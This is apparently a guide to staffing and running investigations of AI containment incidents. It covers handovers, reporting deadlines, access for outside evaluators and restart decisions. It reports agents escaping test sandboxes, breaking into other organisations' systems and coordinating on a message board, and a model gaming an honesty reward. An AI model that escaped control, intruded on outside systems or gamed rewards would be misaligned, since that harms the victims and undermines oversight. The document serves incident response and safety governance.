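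Later work mostly shows that people can learn to hand over more completely and keep doing so. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) analysed 705 electronic handovers. Eight of nine handover elements were still better after 18 months, but readmissions did not change significantly. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an exploratory audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, found improvements in every part of the handover.

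*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* cites research that found lasting gains in safety and communication in a range of settings, but leaves open whether the method would last among more experienced physicians. Senior engineers and researchers may well be harder to persuade than residents, whose supervisors can require them to use a form.

### Nine handovers

Small losses add up over successive handovers because each shift can pass on only what it received. If each handover keeps 95% of the open items, a team working three shifts a day will have 63% of them left after three days, or nine handovers (0.95⁹). A team that began with 40 open items would have about 25 left and no list of the 15 or so it had lost.

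| Share kept at each handover | Left after six handovers | Left after nine handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 91% |
| 95% | 74% | 63% |
| 90% | 53% | 39% |

A written log breaks this chain, because the ninth shift can read what the first shift wrote. If the records lead logs 95% of the items and each new shift takes in 95% of the log, every shift knows about 90% of the items, however many handovers came before it. Two spoken handovers at 95% each also preserve about 90%, so the log is better from the third handover onwards.

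The percentages are invented, and real losses are not random. People probably forget a doubt sooner than a deadline, so the log should have a separate place for doubts. Staff should close items with a name and a reason, and never delete them. An AI assistant can draft a handover note from the log in seconds, but the note will omit any worry that nobody entered.

### Eight hours or twelve

Twelve-hour shifts need two handovers a day instead of three. With spoken handovers alone, 74% of the items would still be passed on after three days, compared with 63% for eight-hour shifts. With a good log, the difference largely disappears, and the choice depends more on fatigue and on how many staff the company has. Filling eight posts around the clock takes 24 people in eight-hour shifts and 16 in twelve-hour shifts. Eight-hour shifts need three people for each post, and many developers won't have three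 who understand their log storage.

Hospitals faced a similar trade-off when they cut residents' working hours. AHRQ PSNet's *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), a US government summary of the I-PASS study, says that the number of handovers per patient almost certainly rose as a result. Koo, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Accuracy of Handoff by Implementing an Electronic Health Record–generated Tool*, also link shorter hours to more handovers, although residents' well-being apparently improved. Starmer and colleagues argue that hospitals can reduce both fatigue and handover errors by shortening shifts and improving handovers together. But residents had often worked shifts of 24 hours or more, so their experience is a poor guide to choosing between eight-hour and twelve-hour shifts.

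American wildfire agencies plan for one hour of rest for every two hours of work or travel. A commander who keeps people on for more than 16 hours in a day has to justify it. Assignments normally last up to 14 days, followed by days off.

The first commander at Yarnell Hill worked a final shift of more than 30 hours, which would call for at least 15 hours of rest. By the day the fire started, he had worked 28 days in a row, and Wildland Fire Associates think that fatigue affected his decisions. People can follow the rest guidelines and still be exhausted. Both investigations found that the hotshots were within the guidelines, although they had worked 28 of the previous 30 days.

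For borrowed staff, the hours should count from the start of their normal working day. The commander in the invented case began work at 09:00, so he should stop by 01:00, even though he has commanded for less than seven hours.

Twelve-hour shifts with half an hour of overlap seem reasonable for command and containment during the first two or three days. In the I-PASS study, a handover session covered about 11 patients, so it took a little under half an hour. The leads should change at least an hour before or after the commander, so the whole team is never new at once.

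Once the model is contained, the search for causes can usually stop overnight. Investigators who sleep and return in the morning still have their doubts and half-formed ideas, and they don't have to explain them to a night shift.

### Short rotations at the CDC

Staff changes also cause trouble in responses that last for months. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the CDC relied heavily on borrowed employees to lead and staff its response, and assignments of 30 to 60 days were common. The CDC's 2022 review of its performance, based partly on about 120 interviews with staff and outsiders, found that this way of staffing had often led to changing priorities, a lack of continuity, and people whose skills did not fit their posts.

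Pezenik and Haslett (2022), in *Review finds CDC mishandled COVID-19 pandemic response*, also report the finding that turnover "created gaps and other challenges for partners". A state health department, for instance, may have had to explain its problems to a new contact every month or two.

CDC director Rochelle Walensky announced that response leaders would serve for at least six months, according to *CDC director announces shake-up, citing COVID mistakes* (Stobbe, 2022). The review had also recommended permanent leaders for emergency responses, trained staff to join them for six months to a year, and a backup or co-lead in every key post.

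Short rotations use up trained leaders quickly. CDC's *Office of Readiness and Response Readiness Report* (2023) counts 84 graduates of its training programme for incident managers since 2017. If each served once, they could fill about 14 posts for a year with 60-day rotations, or 42 with six-month rotations.

Longer postings need not take up more of people's time overall. In 2022, 3,307 employees worked about 3.8 million hours on the COVID-19 response, an average of roughly 29 full-time weeks each. Many must have worked on it for far longer than 60 days in total, perhaps in several stints.

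By February 2024 the CDC had expanded its responder programme to include all its staff and completed just over 75% of the roughly 160 actions in its wider reform. It was still monitoring their effects, so there is no good evidence yet that longer postings improved its responses.

People who worked in other emergencies had similar complaints. *Social Mobilization and Community Engagement Central to the Ebola Response* describes organisations in West Africa that sent staff for only weeks at a time, which undermined continuity and frustrated coordination. In *Perspectives on deployment of humanitarian workers through operational partnerships*, a study of the health response to the Rohingya refugee crisis, some interviewees wanted team leads to stay longer but recognised that few people could sustain the early workload. *Leadership, politics, and communication* also criticises short deployments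 but notes the exhaustion that COVID-19 caused.

Most of this evidence is participants' opinions. They would easily notice the confusion when a leader left, but might not notice the mistakes of a tired leader who stayed. The CDC's idea of a co-lead is attractive because it deals with both problems.

### Who should stay until the end

An AI investigation may last only five or six weeks, as OpenAI's did between its July alert and its August report, so its leaders can reasonably stay until the end. This requires an exception to the weekly roster of commanders. A commander running an investigation keeps it when his week on call ends, and the next person on the roster takes over new alerts. The same second commander should relieve him each night.

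The cause lead should stay too, because she knows how weak the evidence was when the team rejected an explanation, and the log may record only the rejection. The records lead should stay because a log becomes hard to search when each keeper organises it differently. Each outside organisation should also have the same contact on the team throughout, since it cannot read the log to find out what the last contact promised. Each of these people needs a named deputy for nights and days off.

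Containment engineers and transcript readers can rotate more freely than the cause lead because their work divides into separate pieces. If the cause lead has to leave, her successor should work beside her for at least a day first.

### A handover note for the invented case

At 19:00 the commander warned the deputy on call to expect to take over after midnight, so the deputy has had some sleep. Two fresh engineers join her, one from security and one from infrastructure. Everyone else goes home until 09:00.

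A small night shift has risks. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* calls the start of the night shift in hospitals particularly critical, because the doctor on duty has more patients, knows few of them and has less help from senior colleagues. The commander therefore writes down when to wake somebody.

| Part of the note | Entry |
|---|---|
| Transfer | 00:30, infrastructure manager to deputy commander. He keeps his phone on and returns at 10:00 |
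| Severity | Contained, as far as we know |
| Summary | 17:10, scoring program flagged 19 of 50 runs. Two readers agree that 12 contain forbidden actions and that the program misjudged 7. All internal use paused since 18:30. Six of the seven listed copies are off the network |
| At work tonight | Deputy commander. Security engineer, containment. Infrastructure engineer, logs and timeline |
| Actions | Security engineer: find the seventh copy, report every two hours. Infrastructure engineer: check by 01:30 that our saved logs open. Commander: report to the chief executive at 08:00 |
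| Promises | A cloud provider is holding its network logs for us until 07:00. Ring before then and ask for a copy. The internal tools team expects an update by 09:00 |
| Open questions | Did the program miss anything in the 31 runs it did not flag? Nobody has read them. Were the instructions clear? Two of three colleagues think so |
| Doubts | The independent evaluator finds 3 of the 12 confirmed runs borderline. The training investigator saw similar actions in 2 transcripts of other work, but has read only 12 |
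| If this happens | Seventh copy is running: disconnect it, then wake the containment lead. Any sign of activity outside the company: warn the organisation at risk and wake the lawyer. Anyone asks to restart the model: refuse |
| Not tonight | No reruns, no changes to the scoring program, no deletions |

At 00:20 the deputy repeats the main points and begins by saying that the model is contained. The outgoing commander corrects her, because nobody has found the seventh copy. She changes the severity entry to "six copies contained, one missing" and asks the security engineer to report every hour instead of every two. At 00:30 she announces in the incident channel that she is in command, and he goes home.

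## Working with outside investigators, affected companies and governments

At 03:40 the security engineer on the night shift finds the seventh copy of the model. Someone left it running on an old test machine with internet access, and the logs show the model logged in to a software supplier's customer database. He disconnects the machine and wakes the containment lead. The deputy commander wakes the lawyer and starts looking for someone to ring at the supplier.

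The response now needs a liaison officer. She has to warn the supplier within the hour, even though she knows very little. She also has to make sure regulators get written reports by their legal deadlines, and the lawyer will want those reports to be accurate in every detail. If the company admits independent investigators, she has to arrange weeks of access for them, even though they may publish things the company dislikes.

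One person can handle all the outside contacts on the first night, when the work is mostly phone calls. By the third day, an engineer should work with the affected companies, the lawyer should deal with the authorities, and a researcher who did not help build the model should work with the independent investigators. The person who arranges the investigators' access should not also draft the company's public statement, because they would be tempted to adjust one to suit the other.

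### Warning the companies affected

A useful warning to the supplier lists which accounts the model used, when it used them, which internet addresses it came from and what it read or changed. It also gives the name and phone number of an engineer who will answer at any hour. It can leave out why the model did it, because nobody knows yet and the supplier can change its passwords without that information.

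Reaching the right person at an affected organisation can take longer than writing the message. Three days after Anthropic began notifying the organisations its models had broken into, it was still trying to reach one of them. An unexpected call at night from someone who says their company's AI has accessed your database also sounds a lot like fraud. The liaison officer should give a phone number that the affected organisation can check on the AI company's website, and should never ask for a password.

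An incident may have more than one victim. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI's agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms. It adds that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. The liaison officer should therefore ask early whether an affected company has called the police and what evidence they want kept.

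Other AI developers may also need a warning, especially if the fault lies in a test environment that several of them bought from the same supplier. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement is voluntary, but each member should at least know whom to contact at the others.

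### Reporting deadlines

Deadlines under the main AI laws run from different events. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, but a developer that convenes a team in December may still be investigating then. Lawyers should check the columns marked "confirm" against the official texts before anyone relies on them, because legislators keep changing the rules. New York, for instance, amended its act after the governor signed it.

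| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline (confirm) | Start date (confirm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control of a model. Harm from a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
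| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Much the same kinds of incident as in California | 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models | "Without undue delay", to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
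| EU code of practice, for developers that signed it | The developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm. Then updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution | Published July 2025. It sets out how signatories can meet the Act's duties |

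California's 15-day deadline can be tight for the deception trigger, because somebody has to judge whether the model was deceiving the company or had merely misunderstood its task. In the 2026 incidents, researchers spent weeks on that question. The cause lead should therefore give the lawyer a provisional view by about day ten, including any disagreements. Most of the other Californian triggers require death, injury or a catastrophe, so a model could break into several companies without meeting those conditions.

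New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will be harder for a team to meet. On the third day of the hypothetical case, people will still be reading transcripts, so the report can cover little more than what happened, what the company has stopped and what it does not know. The records lead can write most of that from the log.

The European code is the strictest for a break-in. It is legally unclear whether its five-day limit would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack came out of an internal test. If it had, the first report would have been due by 25 July, five days after OpenAI's responders found the stolen credentials and four days before staff found the version of the model that they had overlooked. Even an honest report on day five would have been wrong about whether the model was contained. First reports should therefore record when each statement was believed to be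 true, and the lawyer should send corrections without waiting for the next update.

In the invented case, the lawyer starts a sheet listing the time of discovery, 03:40, and every deadline that might apply: 72 hours, five days and 15 days. She includes those she thinks do not apply, with her reasons. She also notes that the supplier now faces a deadline because of the warning. Under EU data protection law, a company generally has 72 hours after it learns of a personal data breach to notify its regulator, so a vague warning wastes some of the supplier's time.

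Politicians' questions arrive later and take longer to answer. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September and asked for answers by 24 September. Among other things, the letter asked for every incident in which agents had escaped containment and every website they had used to coordinate. Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Requests like these can take the records lead away from the investigation for days. The company could give the lead a deputy for this work, or answer from one public timeline.

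### What lawyers protect

Companies often let lawyers direct an investigation so that they can claim legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers out of court. The protection is uncertain. In 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though lawyers had directed the firm's work. The court thought the bank would have commissioned much the same report anyway.

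Legal privilege can also make an investigation worse. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) that lawyers often restrict what forensic investigators write down and whom they share it with. In a model investigation, such restrictions would seriously hamper the night shift, which depends on the written log.

It seems better to keep two records, a log and a separate file for legal advice. The log holds facts, doubts and decisions, and everyone writes it assuming that a court will one day read it. Only the commander, the executives and the lawyers can open the legal file. The lawyer may add to the log and correct it but may not remove anything.

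Some secrecy is legitimate because transcripts may contain other people's passwords, unpatched vulnerabilities, or training methods that a competitor would want. Evaluators who hold such material are also targets. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key to public models from the evaluation group in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) also describes its policy of six confidentiality levels. The strictest limits knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by a codename.

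### Three people at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case of a developer letting in outside investigators during an incident. OpenAI agreed terms on 29 July, eight days after it disclosed the attack. That evening Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR arrived at its offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR as a contractor. They were supposed to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August.

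The three worked on site for six days, or 18 person-days, without a fee. At eight hours a day and the $300 an hour assumed for the invented case, their time was worth about $43,000, roughly a ninth of the $400,000 worth of free model use. They spoke in some depth with nine of OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although METR says that virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The questions did not cover how OpenAI handled the alert of 27 June, although it fell within the period. They also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether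 the attack was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the public report. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty, whereas the investigators' private report to the company contained more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the quotations it had to leave out. It was allowed to tell readers about the scope and terms, and it stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

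The main argument for this arrangement is that it worked quickly and then improved. The investigators arrived while OpenAI's staff still remembered the events clearly. When the investigators found gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied more, and the investigators' understanding changed with each visit. A slower, more formal inquiry might have had better terms, but it could easily have missed the people involved and the records that were soon lost.

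But the investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill. If the company had not invited them back after the first two days, they would have had to base their report on its first, incomplete set of transcripts. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. The team was also very small for an attack by about 700 agents, with three people working for six days.

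METR openly says that it depends on good working relationships with the companies it examines, which helps explain why its investigators worried about discouraging future invitations. The investigators also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. There is no sign that the findings are wrong, but whoever investigates the next developer will have the same reason to be gentle.

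A developer can also cite a narrow inquiry in response to questions the inquiry did not cover. When Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI about its security incidents, the company referred him to the METR and Redwood report, among other documents. His office called the reply insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs. Senator Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had restricted the investigators' access to any information. A developer that cites an outside inquiry should say in the same sentence what the inquiry left out.

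### The access that a full inquiry needs

METR published a much longer list of requirements on 28 July, the day before it signed the agreement with OpenAI. METR accepted that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The table compares METR's list, as summarised by The Decoder, with what two developers have offered.

| What METR asked for | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic's agreement, September |
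|---|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only | "Wide-ranging access", with no public detail on this point |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with more supplied on request | Transcripts from outside the period of the incidents as well |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
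| Searches of the training data | Training was outside the scope | No public detail |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |

METR also said that *ablation* tests would help. In these, researchers retrain the model without part of its training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining a frontier model could be extremely expensive, so these tests will probably remain rare.

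Anthropic's September agreement is clearly better than OpenAI's. It covers all four break-ins by Claude models, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. It is harder to judge whether the agreement works in practice. METR's list of updates, which runs to 5 November, has no report on these incidents, but it also omits the Hugging Face inquiry, so it is not a complete record of what METR has published.

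In October Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's to assess risks in general. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, so outsiders should see the evidence and report their conclusions. It also says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stresses that Anthropic can still require redactions.

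In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removals and printed a table of what it could and could not discuss. This helps readers see how much they are taking on trust, but they still cannot check the reasoning.

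These terms improve on earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review. Anthropic removed nothing, but if it had blocked the review, readers would never have learned that the review existed.

Later projects have also had far more staff time than the Hugging Face inquiry. The acceleration assessment occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is nearly 140 person-days, compared with 18 for the inquiry at OpenAI. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of assessors, including METR. Another, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, or about 520 person-days if they work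 full-time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. None of these projects is an incident investigation, but the assessors could be very useful in one, because people who already have accounts, desks and signed terms can start within hours. Their contracts should say whether the incident commander may call them in.

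### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the three published an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They addressed it to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

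OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it calls a breach of trust. It says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It has not said publicly what they shared or how.

The three researchers give a different account of their dismissals. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to Korbak, the company said it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also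 fear that the company's statements about the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak freely.

The public record does not settle which account is right, but the dispute matters for planning an investigation either way. Employees who think they could be fired for talking to an evaluator will say less, and the evaluator may not notice. But if employees pass on secrets carelessly, the company will admit fewer evaluators. Written rules agreed beforehand reduce both risks.

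### Who may say what to an evaluator

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may not publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

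The rule guards against gossip and misunderstandings, and it may make employees more willing to talk. But it works poorly when an incident inquiry most needs testimony. If an engineer says that her manager told her to ignore an alert, there may be no document to prove it, and the company decides whether to confirm it. An incident agreement should let investigators publish an unconfirmed account if they label it as unconfirmed and include the company's reply.

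American law does not protect employees who speak to a private evaluator such as METR. California's SB 53 covers only certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with the relevant authority inside the company. The contract or company policy therefore needs to protect employees who speak to an evaluator.

The company in the invented case could use a one-page sheet like this.

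| Information | Who may share it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, prompts and settings of the runs under investigation | Anyone on the team | Through the shared workspace, which keeps a record |
| An employee's own view of what happened and why | Any employee | No approval needed, and no manager in the room. The evaluator does not name her without her consent |
| The existence of other incidents or earlier warnings | Any employee | The liaison officer then arranges access to the records |
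| Training data and methods | Training investigator | On the company's machines, without copying |
| Passwords, unrepaired vulnerabilities, victims' data | Containment lead | Only what the evaluator needs, after removing live passwords |
| Legal advice | General counsel | In writing |

The general counsel and the evaluator sign the sheet before any incident, and every employee on the response gets a copy on arrival. Under its terms, nobody can be disciplined for following it in good faith. An employee who is unsure can answer "I need to check", and the liaison officer then has four hours to decide. She records every refusal with a reason, and the evaluator may publish how many there were and what they concerned.

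Some managers will want a lawyer in every interview. This would protect the company from careless remarks, but it would also make cautious employees more guarded. Offering each employee their own lawyer seems a reasonable compromise.

### How air crash investigators handle the same problem

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and is independent of transport regulators. For major accidents, it keeps a "go-team" on call, with three or four to more than a dozen specialists in subjects such as engines, weather and human performance. They take turns on duty, much like the roster of commanders at a developer. One of them, the investigator-in-charge, leads the investigation.

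The board also needs people who know the aircraft, and most of them work for the manufacturer or the airline. Under its *party system*, the board invites organisations with useful expertise to become parties, and their engineers join working groups that the board's specialists lead. The Federal Aviation Administration is a party by law. Parties help to establish the facts and may submit their own proposed findings, but the board's staff do the analysis, and its members vote on the probable cause. Parties cannot send lawyers to take part.

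This is close to the evaluation owner's role as an adviser, except that under the party system the outsiders run the investigation and the company's engineers take part by invitation. At OpenAI, the company ran the investigation and invited the outsiders.

Parties to an investigation must not release information about it without the board's approval. The board removed Tesla from an investigation in 2018 after the carmaker published details of a fatal crash. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company discussed a door-plug accident with reporters. So the board also restricts who may speak, but it is independent of the company and can punish it.

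A weakness of the party system is that a manufacturer facing lawsuits helps gather the evidence about its own product. The risk is smaller because the board can legally demand records that a party would prefer to withhold. Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of damages suits, which gives companies a little less reason to dispute their wording.

### Disease investigators who wait for an invitation

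The CDC usually works by consent. When a state health department wants help with an outbreak, it can request an *Epi-Aid*. The CDC then sends a small team, often including officers from its two-year training programme for disease investigators, which typically stays for one to three weeks. The state remains in charge while the team helps with a defined question.

The inquiry at OpenAI was much like this, in that a few experts made a short visit and the host set the question. The advantages of this arrangement are speed and trust. A health department is more likely to ask for help early if it knows the visitors will not take over, and the same is probably true of a developer.

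But the health department usually had not caused the outbreak. It wants to know which restaurant sold the contaminated lettuce, and the answer seldom embarrasses it. A developer that invites investigators is asking them to examine its own product, and possibly its own negligence. Inviting them therefore works well for finding out why a model behaved as it did, because the developer needs that answer too. It is a much weaker way to find out whether the company ignored warnings, and OpenAI left that question out.

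### Should there be an NTSB for AI?

After the July attack, lawmakers mainly proposed measures other than accident investigations. A bipartisan group of six House members proposed compulsory security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce, according to an article on the website of Representative Lieu's office. Another bill would let federal authorities halt AI models. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that three state legislators asked the companies to make a pact among themselves. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies have promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Accident investigators have to come when a company's precautions fail, so they can't agree on a date in advance, as auditors do when they examine those precautions.

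The strongest argument for a standing investigator is that it could do what voluntary inquiries have done poorly. It could secure logs that a congressman could not obtain by letter, choose its own dates and questions, and examine the company's response as well as the model. It could also compare incidents across companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on the internal models of four developers, and METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. There are too many to investigate each one fully, but enough to suggest that someone should look for patterns among them.

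The agency would be difficult to staff. Covering the eight skills an investigation needs, with each specialist on duty one week in four, would take 32 people, most of whom could earn far more at a developer. The agency would also have to protect secrets worth billions of dollars. And it would have to work faster than the National Transportation Safety Board, which often takes one to two years to reach a final report. By then, a developer may have replaced the model several times. The board's preliminary reports, which usually appear within about a month and set out facts without naming a cause, are a better example for AI investigations.

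A small agency that investigates only the most serious incidents, such as a model breaking into an outside organisation, seems worth the cost. It should be able to order a developer to preserve evidence from the first hour, and it should be able to send in its own team within a day or two. The developer's staff would still have to contain the model, since outsiders could not learn the developer's systems fast enough. They would then serve as parties to the investigation.

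Until such a body exists, a developer can create part of it by contract. The contract can give an evaluator the right to start an inquiry after any incident above a stated severity, to choose the period and questions it covers, and to publish the findings, except for specified secrets, even if the developer objects. Paying in advance into a fund that the developer does not control would make the evaluator less dependent on being invited back. A developer will find these terms easiest to accept before an incident, when it does not yet know what investigators might find.

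## Ending the investigation and preparing for the next

By the nineteenth day of the invented investigation, the supplier has changed its passwords and every copy of the model is locked away. Twelve people still meet at 09:00 every day, though four of them have little left to do. Their managers are asking for them back, and the training team is asking for its model back.

The commander should decide separately on requests to release staff, to close the investigation and to turn the model back on. Staff can be released before anyone knows the full cause of the behaviour, and the commander can close the investigation while the model stays off.

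### When to close

Google's first reason to declare an incident is needing a second team's help. By the same reasoning, a temporary team can close when the remaining work no longer needs several departments under one commander. The commander should write the closing criteria in the first few days, before people are tired enough to accept weak ones.

| Criterion | How somebody checks it | Day 19 |
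|---|---|---|
| Every copy of the model is off or locked away | An engineer who did not make the first list compiles another, and the two match | Met |
| The search for similar cases is good enough | It finds at least 18 of the 20 planted transcripts, and people have read everything it marked as serious | Met |
| Affected organisations have what they need | The supplier confirms this in writing | Met |
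| The company has filed every report due so far | The lawyer goes through her sheet of deadlines | Met |
| The team can explain the behaviour, or say why it cannot | Two researchers from outside the investigation try to refute the explanation | Partly met |
| Other people can use the records | Someone new to the case finds five items within half an hour | Not met |

The fifth criterion lets a team close an investigation without a complete explanation. AISI's researchers still had open questions nearly three months after their alert, and keeping a whole response team together to answer them would have made little sense.

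Each unfinished question needs one named owner, because an entry such as "Alignment team to follow up" usually leads to no follow-up. In the invented case, unclear instructions seem to explain most of the 12 confirmed runs, but not the similar actions in the model's other work. The cause lead takes on that question for eight weeks at eight hours a week, and her manager agrees to the hours in writing. The entry also lists what would reopen the investigation, such as the same behaviour in a different model.

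### Releasing people in stages

Wildfire teams call this *demobilisation*, and their planning staff start preparing for it well before the fire is out. Before leaving, each crew takes a check-out form to the units that lent it equipment or need its paperwork.

An AI developer can do the same in about 15 minutes per person. The records lead collects the person's notes, asks what is still open, and has someone remove any special access. The last step is easy to forget, but it matters because an account that can read every transcript and stop every run is useful in an emergency, and an intruder could misuse it if it were still active a year later.

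The transcript readers can leave first, then the containment engineers once the two lists of copies match. The cause lead, the records lead and the commander leave last. Keeping the four idle people for another week would cost $48,000 at the $300 an hour assumed earlier. Releasing them too early does less harm if their managers agree that the commander can recall them within the next two weeks.

### Who decides on a restart

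The training team should apply for a restart and supply the evidence, but it should not make the decision, because its schedule depends on the answer. The delegation letter gives the decision to the chief executive, who must first get written advice from the safety advisers. The chief executive may be just as eager to have the model back, especially if the company has promised it to customers. The letter should therefore also say that if the advisers object, the board's safety committee decides.

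An application should specify which version of the model will run. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and continued from a version that had not yet learned these habits. By contrast, when OpenAI restarted on 7 July, it changed the server but kept the same model.

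The test may need repair too. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Restarting such a test without removing or repairing the impossible tasks would recreate much of the temptation.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic restarted

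After the July incidents, both companies resumed work piece by piece. The table shows how things stood in the second half of August.

| | OpenAI, 18 August | Anthropic, 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| What it had paused | Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and, for two weeks, reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, internal ones briefly, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks |
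| What it cleared | Each type of work individually | Evaluations and training environments, by level of risk |
| Main conditions | Stronger isolation, less network access and wider monitoring, with the strictest rules for cyber work and Astra models | Software that blocks escape attempts, stronger isolation for high-risk tests, and a set of practices for outside testers |
| What was still on hold | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads | Some high-risk environments, awaiting manual review or better monitoring software |
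| Who approves a restart | A planned protocol will clarify this | Not published |

Most of these conditions concern the model's containment. Anthropic resumed its cyber evaluations while it was still investigating why its models had behaved as they did. It had searched recent internal evaluations and found no model breaking out of its sandbox, though models had made use of several misconfigured settings, which it was still correcting. Resuming evaluations before an investigation ends is defensible because researchers need to run a model to understand it. Training is riskier because the model learns from whatever happens, including being blocked. Anthropic therefore modified its blocking software for training so that models would not learn to evade it.

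OpenAI also held back its largest run until smaller runs had produced more evidence of aligned behaviour. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which seems the right order because that work helps determine whether other work should resume.

Anthropic's practices for outside testers would make a good restart checklist for any developer. Testers verify the network settings before every evaluation, let the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution. They also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement like "You do not have internet access" becomes false if someone leaves a connection open.

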